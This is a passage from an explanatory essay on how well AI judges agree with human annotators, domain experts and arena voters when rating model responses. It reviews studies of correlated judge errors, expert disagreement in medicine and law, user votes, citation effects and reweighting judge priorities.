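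Using Claude to select items for review could also have biased the results towards the AI judges. Nobody reviewed mistakes that the annotator and Claude shared, but when Claude wrongly disagreed with the annotator, the item went to the author, who might have overturned a correct decision. Li and colleagues warn that Claude may fail in the same ways as the judges under study. They also acknowledge that the annotator and the author were members of the team, not ordinary raters.

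For the 20 items on which both judges agreed with the label, the adjudication confirmed 18 of the labels and left two undecided. This is some evidence that the annotator wasn't rejecting labels indiscriminately. But 20 items are too few to estimate how often the judges and the label are wrong together, and discrepant analysis misses those errors.

### Why another AI judge is a weak tie-breaker

Careful adjudication is slow, so a developer may ask another AI judge to settle disputes instead. Thakur and colleagues tested this by giving Llama 3.1 405B the same disputes as their independent assessor, with the same prompt as GPT-4o. When the original assessors had worked from scratch, Llama's kappa with GPT-4o was 0.60, compared with 0.29 for the independent assessor. When the original assessors had seen GPT-4o's label, the figures were 0.46 and 0.27. Using Llama as the tie-breaker would have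 made GPT-4o's lead over the original assessors look much larger.

Llama might have agreed with GPT-4o because both were right or because both made the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measures how much models' mistakes overlap. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or leaves it open, and the majority of 100 human labels served as the correct answer. The models also judged 1,000 response pairs from RewardBench.

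The calculation starts with φ, the average correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if a mistake by one tells you nothing about the other, and 1 if they always fail on the same items. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is then

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

On RewardBench φ was 0.44, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) ≈ 2.0 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.44, or about 2.3. A majority vote of the nine was right on 92.7% of the pairs, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge.

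In the earlier example, a judge with 87.7% accuracy is right in 70% of its disputes with a less accurate annotator. The developer could then ask a second, equally accurate AI judge and find that it agrees with the first.

- If the two judges err independently, the second is wrong in 12.3% of the cases where the first is wrong. Its support raises the chance that the first judge is right from 70% to 94%.
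- If their errors have a correlation of 0.44, the second is wrong in about 51% of those cases. Its support then raises the chance only to 81%.

In the correlated case, the human label is right in almost one in five disputes where both judges reject it. The developer who assumed independence would expect about one in seventeen.

Judges can all agree and still be wrong. In one of the language tests in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

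Choosing judges from different companies didn't prevent them from making similar errors. In the same test, the three pairs of models with the most similar errors were all from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more similar. More elaborate ways of combining the votes barely helped, because the votes contained little independent information.

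These figures may overstate how much the judges' errors overlap. If a label is wrong and all nine judges are right, the calculation counts nine shared errors, and Li and colleagues found such labels in RewardBench. But bad labels probably aren't the main explanation, because the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes on 179 items where at least 80% of the human annotators had agreed. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may differ, although GPT-6 Astra also failed on most of the items that were hardest for earlier judges.

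People's errors overlapped less than the AI judges' errors did. On the language tests, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* estimates that ten human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine AI judges. The human figure is probably somewhat too high, since human votes also defined the correct answers. If a second person is as accurate as another AI judge, that person's label should be more useful than the AI judge's for settling a dispute, provided the person hasn't read the first judge's reasoning.

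## Experts as adjudicators

If a second person breaks ties better than a second AI judge, a developer will want that person to know the subject, because experts can see errors that others miss. In Wu and Aji's experiment, the experts penalized badly wrong answers far more than the crowdworkers did. Similarly, a dietitian may notice that a well-organized meal plan contains dangerous advice for a diabetic when another reader would notice only the organization.

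Experts sometimes disagree about which response is better, and then at most one of them can be right. They often work quickly, and they can miss errors even in their own field. In a study by Huang and colleagues, PhD students accepted many planted errors in reports on research questions the students had proposed themselves. An expert may also care about things the user doesn't, such as professional phrasing or the layout of a spreadsheet.

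### Dietitians and psychologists against GPT-4

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, compared experts, crowdworkers and an AI judge on the same response pairs. They wrote 25 prompts about diet and 25 about mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo answer each one. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer in their own field. GPT-4 and ten crowdworkers per field also chose between the answers.

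| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 with crowdworkers | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, with crowdworkers | 76% | 76% |

GPT-4 agreed with the crowdworkers more than with the experts, but the difference depends on very few prompts. All eight of GPT-4's agreement figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests that each is the share of 25 prompts on which GPT-4 matched a group's overall choice. If so, GPT-4 matched the dietitians on 16 prompts and the crowdworkers on 20, a difference that could easily be chance. Across both fields, the counts would be 31 and 40 out of 50, a borderline result (p ≈ 0.05). Szymanski and colleagues report p < 0.0001, but 50 prompts are too few to justify that much confidence.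 On the same assumption, telling GPT-4 to act as an expert would have changed its choice on a net total of one prompt per comparison.

The experts' written reasons are more informative than the percentages. One dietitian objected to a misleading claim about carbohydrates and risk. Another wanted the answer to warn a diabetic about the dangers of a ketogenic diet. A psychologist called a response harmful because it told someone what condition they probably had from a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often failed to identify such problems, and its explanations tended to repeat details from the prompt or the answers.

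Another dietitian or psychologist could check these objections against clinical guidelines. If an objection holds up, the first expert found something GPT-4 missed, and that expert's label should take precedence even if the other answer reads better.

Other reasons concerned how to talk to a client. The experts liked short, simple answers, while GPT-4 often treated more detail as greater clarity. One psychologist preferred a brief answer because a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder might find a long one worrying. Someone who has treated many patients can probably predict such reactions better than GPT-4, but it is still a prediction, and the researchers asked no patients. The experts also favored answers that sent people to a professional. (They may be right, but dietitians aren't disinterested judges of whether people should see a dietitian.)

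Agreement also varied with the question. When asked which answer was more accurate, GPT-4 agreed with the psychologists 80% of the time and with the dietitians 56%. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that conflicting dietary advice and diet fads make nutrition harder for a language model. This is plausible, but each percentage probably comes from only about ten comparisons.

Nobody adjudicated the pairs on which the experts and GPT-4 disagreed, so the study doesn't show how often the experts were right. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a current one may catch more of the clinical errors.

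*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in a larger study, which tested 11 language models on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with human labels. (It is unrelated to Tan and colleagues' JudgeBench.) When the labels were scores on a scale, every model's scores correlated better with those of non-experts than with those of experts. The researchers suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features that language models also pick up, while experts apply stricter criteria, but they call this speculative.

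The tasks could also explain the difference, because most of the datasets have labels from only one of the two groups. One safety dataset, DICES-350, has separate labels from experts and crowdworkers, and GPT-4o agreed about equally poorly with both (kappas of −0.20 and −0.22). Bavaresco and colleagues also left preferences between two responses for later work. Their result is a reason to check a judge against experts before using it in a specialist field, but it doesn't show that a judge is wrong when it disagrees with an expert.

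### How well experts agree with each other

An AI judge that matches experts 65% of the time is doing better than that figure suggests, because experts often disagree with each other too. OpenAI measured both kinds of agreement in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test built from the work of 44 occupations. On 220 tasks, professionals compared finished work, such as reports, spreadsheets and slide decks, with one version produced by a human expert and the other by an AI model. The graders worked in the relevant occupation, saw no names on the work, took more than an hour per comparison on average, and explained their choices in writing.

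A grader's verdict counts as 1 for the AI's work, 0 for the human's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two verdicts H₁ and H₂ is

1 − |H₁ − H₂|,

so two graders who choose the same side score 1, opposite choices score 0, and a tie against a win scores 0.5. Picking a side at random would score 50% on average. The experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time by this measure, and an automatic grader based on GPT-5 agreed with them 65.7% of the time.

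The agreement formula used earlier to estimate accuracy without a trusted label can turn these figures into a rough estimate of who is right in a dispute. Suppose there are no ties, every comparison has a right answer, and the experts are equally accurate and err independently of each other and of the grader. Then (1 + b²)/2 = 0.708, so each expert is right 82% of the time and the automatic grader 74%. A single expert would be right in about 62% of disputes with the grader. A majority vote of three experts would be right 92% of the time overall and in about 79% of disputes with the grader.

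So one professional's judgment, even after an hour's work, gives a developer only a modest reason to overrule the AI, and a panel's gives a much better one. But assuming that experts judge independently favors them, because people in the same occupation may share conventions about how a document should look. Those conventions raise their agreement whether or not the client cares about them. Patwardhan and colleagues say that graders often considered style, format and aesthetics as well as correctness, and that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors.

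The expert graders may also have recognized some of the AI's work, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. The automatic grader agreed less with experts about work from OpenAI's more capable models. It may be biased toward output like its own, but experts also agreed less with each other when the AI's work was better, so these comparisons were probably harder.

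In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), three small AI judges compared AI and expert work on GDPval tasks and agreed with each other 72.3% to 77.2% of the time. These rates are higher than the experts' 70.8%, even though the measure counts only identical verdicts. But the judges received the same scoring guide and may share errors, so their higher agreement is weak evidence that they judge better than experts who spent an hour on each comparison.

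Physicians disagree often even about narrower questions. In HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of health advice, they decided whether a chatbot's response met a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians and found disagreement in 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of all verdicts were "met", two people who answered "met" at random 77% of the time would disagree in 35% of cases. The physicians' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore only about 0.36.

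HealthBench compares graders by macro F1, which takes one person's labels as the target and averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so that a grader can't score well just by saying "met" every time. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 against the physicians, who scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the theme. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, reports results slightly less favorable to AI. On 52 of the original HealthBench cases, AI graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 against the physicians, who scored 0.728 against each other.

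Replacing the harshest and most lenient physicians would barely help. Differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Missing information mattered more:

| What the prompt was like | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Medical knowledge itself uncertain | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

The physicians disagreed no more often when medicine had no settled answer than when nothing was uncertain. They disagreed roughly twice as often when the prompt left out information they needed, such as details about the patient. One physician may assume the patient is a healthy adult and another may assume a frail one, and each may be right for the patient they have in mind. A third physician would break the tie but wouldn't supply the missing information. However, these categories of uncertainty explain only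 about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Agreement is much higher when everyone has a reference answer. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, had three trained annotators with relevant knowledge score each of 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1 against a reference. The annotators' average kappa with each other was 0.801. The researchers then ran 54 AI judges on the same answers and put 27 of them in a top tier. To qualify, a judge's scores had to correlate closely with the annotators' average, and its agreement with the annotators could not fall too far below their agreement with each other:

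z = (judge's kappa − average human kappa) / standard deviation of human kappas.

A z between −1 and 1 counts as human-like, and a z above 1 counts as "super-consistent". Four models exceeded 1, including Mixtral 8x22B, whose kappa was 0.813. Han and colleagues say such a score could mean greater reliability or an oversimplified view of difficult answers.

The cutoff is unreliable because three annotators make only three pairs, so one unusual annotator can greatly change the standard deviation. As with the alternative annotator test, a judge can also pass by making the same mistakes as the annotators. The study's main lesson for disputes is that a correct reference greatly increases agreement between people and AI judges, as Krumdick and colleagues also found.

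The table compares the studies. The measures differ, so the figures are comparable within a row but not between rows.

| Study | Measure | Experts with each other | AI judge with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szymanski and colleagues, dietetics | Agreement rate | 75% | 64% |
| Szymanski and colleagues, mental health | Agreement rate | 72% | 60% |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Agreement, half credit for a tie against a win | 70.8% | 65.7% |
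| HealthBench, from Borgohain and Mariathas | Macro F1 | 0.57–0.73, by theme | 0.709 |
| *JHealthBench-L*, original HealthBench cases | F1 | 0.728 | 0.667–0.674 |
| Han and colleagues, with reference answers | Kappa | 0.801 | 0.813 for Mixtral 8x22B |

Without a reference answer, the AI judges did about as well as another expert would have, or worse. That favors the expert in a dispute, but only if the experts agree because of shared knowledge, since a shared habit would produce the same figures.

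### Attorneys and longer answers

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, looked for such habits by giving attorneys responses with an intended order of quality. The researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to produce "excellent", "good" and "intermediate" work for each of 30 legal tasks, such as summarizing a credit agreement or preparing objections to a subpoena. The instructions varied six qualities together, including precision, completeness and depth of analysis.

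Fifty-one lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience then judged the results. On some tasks they compared the three versions two at a time, and on others they scored each version with a rubric, a list of criteria that other legal experts had written for the task. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a comparison and 4.7 minutes for a rubric score.

The researchers combined all the lawyers' judgments on each task and used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how well the resulting order matched the intended one. The correlation is 1 if the orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. It averaged 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubric scores.

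Individual attorneys were less reliable than the 0.908 suggests. A single comparison favored the higher-quality version 66.9% of the time, and a single pair of rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time. The difference comes from combining judgments. If 17 attorneys each independently have a 66.9% chance of choosing the better version, their majority will be right about 93% of the time. A developer who asks one attorney to settle a dispute can expect the better version to be chosen only about 67% of the time.

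Much of the attorneys' success may also have come from a preference for length. The higher-quality version was longer in 99.3% of the comparisons. Yang and colleagues therefore had 12 of the attorneys judge 300 pairs again, after Claude rewrote the lower-quality version to be longer than the excellent one. The attorneys chose the excellent version 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

To estimate how much of the original preference went with length, the researchers assumed that being longer had helped the excellent version as much as being shorter later hurt it. With L for the effect of length and Q for everything else,

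0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L

0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L.

Subtracting one from the other gives L = 0.133, and so Q = 0.070. Length accounted for about two thirds of the attorneys' original preference above chance. With equal lengths, they would have chosen the excellent version about 57% of the time.

This doesn't prove that the attorneys were biased. The longer rewrite may have contained more useful analysis, and thorough legal work is often longer. But if they were biased, adding attorneys would make the verdict worse, because a larger panel, whether of people or AI judges, cancels out separate errors but amplifies shared ones. If each attorney chose the excellent version 43.7% of the time, a majority of 17 would choose it only about 30% of the time.

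GPT-5.4, the AI judge, chose the higher-quality version in 59.9% of comparisons, seven percentage points less often than the attorneys. However, its choices were harder to predict from surface features such as word count and the number of headings. A model that predicted choices from these features scored 0.57 for GPT-5.4 and 0.67 for the attorneys, where 0.5 is chance. GPT-5.4 may have been worse at recognizing good legal work, or it may have favored long documents less. Nobody adjudicated its disagreements with the attorneys, so the data can't show which.

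Seniority isn't a clear guide to which experts to trust either. Attorneys with four to seven years' experience chose the higher-quality version 74.3% of the time, compared with 55.7% for those with at least 20 years. The senior attorneys may have been less careful, or they may have recognized that the supposedly better versions were mostly just longer, in which case the best experts got the lowest scores.

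The result also doesn't show that rubrics are useless. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) points out that the instructions moved every quality up or down together, whereas real answers differ in which legal issues they cover, which is what a rubric records. Nobody had tested these rubrics against graded answers. On about three quarters of the criteria, two versions of different quality received the same points, so the rubrics mostly didn't measure what the instructions had changed.

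The intended order may be wrong in places. With the rubrics, GPT-5.4 ranked the version intended to be better first only 42.7% of the time, because deductions for faults such as invented facts and irrelevant material canceled the extra points that version earned. If GPT-5.4 applied those deductions correctly, some "excellent" documents contained more errors than the shorter ones.

### What a panel should demonstrate

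Panel members should adjudicate blind and separately, ideally with undisputed pairs mixed in with the disputed ones. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a good arrangement, in which three senior physicians judged whether responses met written criteria without seeing one another's verdicts or the AI grader's. The researchers measured each physician's reliability against the verdict of the other two, with a fourth physician deciding when those two disagreed, so that no physician was judged against a standard that included their own label.

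Without this precaution, experts look more reliable than they are. The two Japanese physicians in *JHealthBench-L* scored 0.756 against each other but 0.858 and 0.898 against the final adjudicated labels, presumably because those labels included every verdict the two had already agreed on. Hiding names may also fail if the source is recognizable from the writing, as it sometimes was in GDPval.

The panel should then judge some of the pairs again, after enough time has passed for its members to forget their first verdicts. If an expert picks a different winner on 20% of these pairs, one of the two verdicts on each of them must be wrong, so the expert's average accuracy can't exceed 90%. In HealthBench, no physician graded the same case twice. In research that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who examined the same breast biopsies again repeated their own diagnosis of atypia, a borderline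 finding, only 53% of the time.

An attorney who always prefers the longer document would easily pass that consistency test, even if the longer document were often worse. So the panel also needs to judge pairs with known answers, hidden among the others and about as difficult. Some should contain a planted error, and in some the worse response should be longer and more polished. If the panel misses most of the planted errors, a developer shouldn't let it overrule an AI judge that catches them.

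The developer can also use the panel's error rate on these pairs to correct its other verdicts. If the panel picks the wrong response on 15% of the pairs and sides with the AI judge in 60% of the disputes, the judge is actually right in about 64% of the disputes. This correction works only if the panel's errors don't favor either the AI judge or the human annotators. If most of the errors favor the longer response, the developer should be wary of the panel's verdicts when the two responses differ in length.

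Each expert should also write down a reason before seeing anyone else's. Another person can verify in a minute that "the second response recommends a food this patient is allergic to." "The first has a warmer tone" may also be a good reason, but it shows that the dispute is about what the reader would like, which the reader may be better placed to decide. Written reasons also show when two experts chose the same response for different reasons, one because of a factual error and the other because of the formatting.

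Finally, the experts need to be able to say that a pair has no right answer, or that they can't tell. Li and colleagues' adjudicators had this option and used it in most of the cases where GPT-6 Astra disagreed with JudgeBench's labels. Without it, those cases would have been counted in favor of either the model or the labels. The panel should also say why it can't decide, because the remedy depends on the reason. If both responses are equally good, the developer can record a tie. If the prompt leaves out the patient's age, the developer should add it and ask again, or leave the pair out of the training data.

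## User votes, user intent and matters of taste

The person who wrote a prompt usually knows the details it leaves out, but a panel of experts can't recover them. Public arenas such as Chatbot Arena collect preference labels from the people who write the prompts. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how they can continue the conversation before they vote for one model, a tie or "both are bad".

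The voter knows what the request was for, whereas an AI judge has to infer it from the text. But people often ask about things they don't know, and they can vote without checking the answers. When a judge disagrees with a vote, the judge may have misread the request, or the voter may have missed an error. Both verdicts may also be reasonable, in which case further checking won't show which response is better.

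### How often GPT-4.1 reversed users' votes

Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, compared users' votes with two automatic methods. The votes came from Search Arena, a version of the website for chatbots that search the web, and covered 5,103 prompts with a single response from each chatbot. One method was an ordinary AI judge, GPT-4.1, which gave its reasons and then a verdict. The other also ran on GPT-4.1 but counted the facts that each response covered:

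1. Find the most relevant passages on the web pages that the chatbots cited.
2. Use these passages and the two responses to list the facts that a good answer should contain, about 12.5 per prompt on average.
3. Decide whether each response supports each fact fully, partly or not at all.
4. Prefer the response with the higher score, or call a tie if the scores differ by no more than 0.07.

Users picked a winner in about 3,475 pairs. The table shows how the two methods judged those pairs, with the ties calculated by subtraction.

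| Method | Same winner as the user | Opposite winner | Tie | Match with the user when it named a winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 2,298 | 1,102 | about 75 | 68% |
| Fact counting | 1,862 | 817 | about 796 | 70% |

GPT-4.1 reversed 1,102 votes and fact counting reversed 817, but GPT-4.1 also matched more votes because it almost never called a tie. When the two methods named a winner, they matched the user about equally often. The gap in reversals is therefore weak evidence of which method better identified what users wanted. It also depends on the 0.07 threshold, which the researchers chose after trying several values.

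Across all prompts, GPT-4.1 called a tie in 4.25% of cases. Users called a tie in 20.5% and voted "both are bad" in another 11.4%. By subtraction, GPT-4.1 picked a winner in about nine out of ten of the pairs where the user hadn't.

The judge prompt explains some of this. It gave GPT-4.1 a narrow definition of a tie (the responses cite the same sources and give nearly identical information) and no option to call both responses bad. A user who votes "both are bad" and a judge that picks the less bad response may not disagree about quality.

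A user's tie is harder to interpret. If the judge picks a winner, it may have detected a real difference that the user missed, or one too small for the user to care about. In the second case, a reward model trained on the judge's label will learn to favor one of two responses that the user found equally good.

### Requests with more than one meaning

One Search Arena user typed only the word "Potatoes". One response covered the history and nutritional value of potatoes, and the other covered cooking methods and varieties. Fact counting favored the first response, but the user voted for the second. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues considered both relevant. Knowing more about potatoes would not have helped a judge tell which response this user wanted.

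*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu et al., 2026) gives another example. An Arena user asked, "Whats 1 + 1.. 11 right?" Response A said the answer is 2 but treated the 11 as a joke. Response B corrected the user and explained the difference between adding two numbers and writing them side by side. Of the 21 AI judges in the study, 19 found A funnier and 18 found B more rigorous. Only the user knew whether the question was a joke, and their vote for B suggests it wasn't.

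If judges often misread requests, they should contradict users more often when the prompt is vague. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues found a hint of this for fact counting, which contradicted the user's vote on 19% of 196 ambiguous prompts and 15% of 1,142 prompts that required a lot of knowledge. The difference could be due to chance, and the researchers don't give the same breakdown for the ordinary AI judge.

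The user's label is the better one in such disputes, at least for that user. But a reward model gets only the prompt and the responses. Training it on the "Potatoes" vote would lead it to favor cooking advice for that prompt, and the next person to type it may be writing a history essay. A developer who wants to use votes like this should find out what the user wanted and add it to the prompt.

### Votes from people who may not have checked

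A vote is weaker evidence when the responses differ in accuracy. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of about 137,000 votes on the French government-backed arena Compar:IA, notes that arena rankings measure preference and not accuracy directly. Users may respond to presentation as well as substance, and a long conversation doesn't show how carefully anyone read it. The study also cites earlier research in which adjusting for style changed a ranking, but the researchers couldn't tell whether style had misled voters or was a sign of quality.

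AI judges also respond to presentation, but differently from voters. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) compared seven judges with Chatbot Arena voters. All seven differed from the voters in how their verdicts related to length, creativity and bold text, and GPT-4.1 differed least. These differences don't show which side is biased.

Someone might expect the most accurate judges to predict votes best, but Cao and colleagues' results suggest otherwise. They tested 21 judges on 17 datasets, including JudgeBench, whose labels come from answer keys and tests, and two sets of votes that LMArena, the organization behind Search Arena, had released. These are the judges' scores before any adaptation, on pairs with a labeled winner:

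| Judge | JudgeBench | Arena-Expert votes | General Arena votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 93.5% | 59.0% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.3% | 66.4% | 65.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.4% | 61.9% | 63.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 59.7% | 59.5% | 57.9% |
| Average of 21 judges | 73.2% | 59.6% | 60.4% |

Kimi K3 beat Llama 4 Scout by 34 points on JudgeBench, but the two matched the Arena-Expert votes equally often. The Arena-Expert test had 449 pairs, which gives a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way, so the two models could differ slightly on it, but not by anywhere near 34 points.

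Kimi K3 may have noticed errors that the voters missed. It's also possible that, unlike in JudgeBench, both responses were often acceptable and the voters chose between them on other grounds. The scores can't show how much each explanation contributes, because they only measure agreement with the votes.

Unpredictable voters only partly explain Kimi K3's low score. Gemma 4 31B matched the same votes 7.4 points more often, despite scoring lower on JudgeBench. Part of that difference may be chance, but it suggests that the responses contained some clues to what voters would like and that Kimi K3 gave them less weight than Gemma did.

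### How users, researchers and judges treat citations

Citations let readers check an answer, but they can also make it look reliable to readers who don't check them. *Search Arena* (2025) reports that users favored responses with more citations. Responses that cited technology sites, community platforms and social media tended to do better, while those that cited Wikipedia tended to do slightly worse. This doesn't suggest that voters were mainly rewarding reliable sources, although Wikipedia may have appeared more often in answers that were worse for other reasons.

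*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) studies people who had access to the cited sources. Its main dataset, SciArena, contains 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions, with majority preferences from 102 researchers. Four AI judges compared the same answers without access to the sources.

The analysis separates the number of citations from the variety of sources. Variety is the entropy of the citations,

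H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of citations that go to source i. A response that cites one paper eight times has an entropy of 0. A response that cites four papers twice each has an entropy of 2, although it also contains eight citations. Hou and colleagues then estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, while holding the others constant, including length and unique content.

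When a response's lead in variety grew by one standard deviation, the researchers were 1.8 percentage points more likely to choose it. The same increase in its lead in citations made them 3.5 points less likely to choose it. Variety had a larger effect on the AI judges, raising the likelihood by 5.2 to 7.5 points. More citations made Skywork-Critic, a model trained to compare responses, 12.8 points less likely to choose a response, but had no clear effect on the choices of Gemma 3 and Qwen3.

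The researchers disliked extra citations and Search Arena's users favored them, but the two groups may disagree less than they appear to. Hou and colleagues held variety constant, so their result concerns additional citations that don't broaden the range of sources. Search Arena's users may favor more citations because they bring more sources. The two groups also asked different questions of different chatbots.

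The difference between judges and annotators is more worrying in a second dataset, ResearchQA. Some of its responses had numbered citations with no entry in the reference list, or entries that were never cited. The human annotators, who had or were studying for PhDs, were 10.1 points less likely to choose a response when such mismatches increased by one standard deviation. The judges did not penalize them comparably, although they could have found the mismatches without opening any source. This is a reason to side with the annotator when the two disagree about a response with missing references.

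The judges did react to other changes in the references. Hou and colleagues altered the reference list of one response in each pair and left its text alone. Wrong years or scrambled titles made the judges 5.9 to 20.1 points less likely to prefer the response. Swapping the links so that they no longer matched the titles lowered preference by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the effect was statistically significant for only two of the four judges. For a reader checking a claim, a wrong link is probably a bigger problem than a wrong year.

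ResearchQA provided only 169 usable pairs, all from the same two chatbots. The results for the original responses are also correlations, so annotators may have been reacting to other faults that accompanied careless citations. All four judges were open models from 2025 or earlier, and a current judge with a browser might behave quite differently.

### Why two reasonable readers choose different responses

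Some disagreements would remain even if everyone understood the request and had checked every claim. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined pairs of responses where human annotators disagreed about which was better. The researchers identified the causes of disagreement by studying 100 such pairs from each of two datasets. Three of them then labeled the causes in another 50 pairs from each dataset to see whether their labels matched.

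Length and format were common causes of disagreement. Annotators as a group may prefer long responses, but individuals often disagreed about how much detail they wanted. Some responses suited readers with different backgrounds or goals, and some requests were matters of personal taste. Annotators also disagreed about refusals, even when both chatbots had refused and differed only in how they refused. When an AI judge picks a winner in such a pair, its label doesn't show that people were divided.

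Cao and colleagues investigated whether AI judges disagree because they compare two responses differently on particular attributes, such as clarity or level of detail, or because they give those attributes different weight in the overall verdict. Cao and colleagues call the comparison on each attribute perception and the weighting prioritization.

Researchers asked 21 AI judges about 50,013 response pairs. For each pair, a judge gave an overall verdict and then said which response had more of each of 87 attributes. The researchers asked about each attribute separately, showing the two responses in both orders, which took 182.7 million calls. They counted a comparison only if the judge picked the same response both times.

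When 19 judges compared two home workout routines, 8 preferred routine A and 11 preferred routine B. All 19 found B more specific, and all 18 who gave a consistent answer about insight found A more insightful. The judges agreed on each routine's strengths but disagreed about which mattered more.

This was typical. When two of these judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons that counted. Agreement was lower on attributes related to correctness. Across all 21 judges, those who chose different winners agreed 66.0% of the time on which final answer was more correct and 64.2% of the time on which response was more accurate, when chance would give 50%.

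So the judges agreed least about accuracy, where an outside check could help most. If two judges disagree about which response is more accurate, the difference isn't one of taste, and someone should look up the facts.

The 85.9% also overstates how much the judges agreed. When two judges chose different winners, only 22% of the attribute comparisons counted, because in the rest at least one judge saw no clear difference or changed its answer when the order changed. Treating "no clear difference" as a third answer reverses the result, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.43 for attributes and 0.49 for overall verdicts. The judges usually agreed about differences both saw clearly, but often disagreed about whether there was a clear difference.

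People showed a similar pattern in a small test, in which seven raters compared 23 pairs of responses on two or three attributes each and chose an overall winner. The majority of people and the majority of judges gave the same answer on 54 of 55 attribute comparisons, but they chose the same overall winner in only 13 of the 22 pairs where the people had a majority. On a question about choosing a stand mixer, the people agreed on all three attributes but split evenly over which response was better. The researchers chose pairs with easy-to-see differences, so agreement on attributes would probably be lower in an ordinary dataset.

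### Changing what a judge prioritizes

Cao and colleagues estimated each judge's priorities by predicting its verdicts from its attribute comparisons:

P(judge prefers A) = sigmoid(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇).

Here d is +1 if the judge finds that A has more of an attribute, −1 if B has more, and 0 if the judge gives no consistent answer. Each w is the weight of that attribute, and b measures any general leaning towards A.

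Suppose a judge gives specificity a weight of 1.0 and insight a weight of 0.4, and no other attribute matters. For the workout routines, where B is more specific and A is more insightful, the sum is −1.0 + 0.4 = −0.6, so the judge has a 35% chance of preferring A. If the two weights were swapped, the chance would be 65%.

Each judge's fitted weights were stable. Weights fitted separately on two halves of the data had correlations of at least 0.91 after a standard correction, while the average correlation between different judges was 0.61. The weights predicted a judge's own verdicts about 82% of the time. They describe the judge's behavior, but not necessarily how it reaches a verdict.

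A developer can replace these weights to make a judge follow a different standard. The researchers kept each judge's attribute comparisons, fitted new weights to the labels in three quarters of each dataset, and tested the result on the remaining quarter. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, but the change varied widely between datasets.

| Labels | Before reweighting | After reweighting |
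|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 65.1% | 94.4% |
| MT-Bench, human labels | 62.1% | 78.5% |
| General Arena votes | 60.4% | 63.8% |
| Arena-Expert votes | 59.6% | 60.2% |
| JudgeBench | 73.2% | 70.9% |

The jump on RM-Bench is misleading. The study used only pairs with a plain correct response and an elaborate incorrect one, so the new weights could score well just by favoring the plainer response. Without RM-Bench, the average gain was 4.0 points.

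The small gains on the Arena votes may reflect the variety of people who vote. A single set of weights can't favor detail for one user and brevity for another. More votes probably wouldn't help much, because the gains leveled off after 128 to 256 labels in a separate test on three datasets.

Reweighting made results worse overall on JudgeBench, where Kimi K3's score fell from 93.5% to 80.5% when the weighted attributes replaced its own verdict. Reweighting can make correctness count for more, but it can't help if the judge's answers about correctness are unreliable, and it may discard reasoning that led the judge to the right verdict.

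If voters overlook wrong dates, weights fitted to their votes will give accuracy too little importance. Reweighting is useful once a developer has decided whose priorities the judge should follow, but it can't determine whose priorities those should be.

### When the form of the question changes the answer

Some of what looks like a difference in taste may come from how researchers collect labels. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students label 720 response pairs from Anthropic's preference data in two ways. In one task, they scored each response separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they compared the two responses and chose one or neither. The researchers converted the scores into preferences by counting the higher-scored response as preferred and equal scores as a tie.

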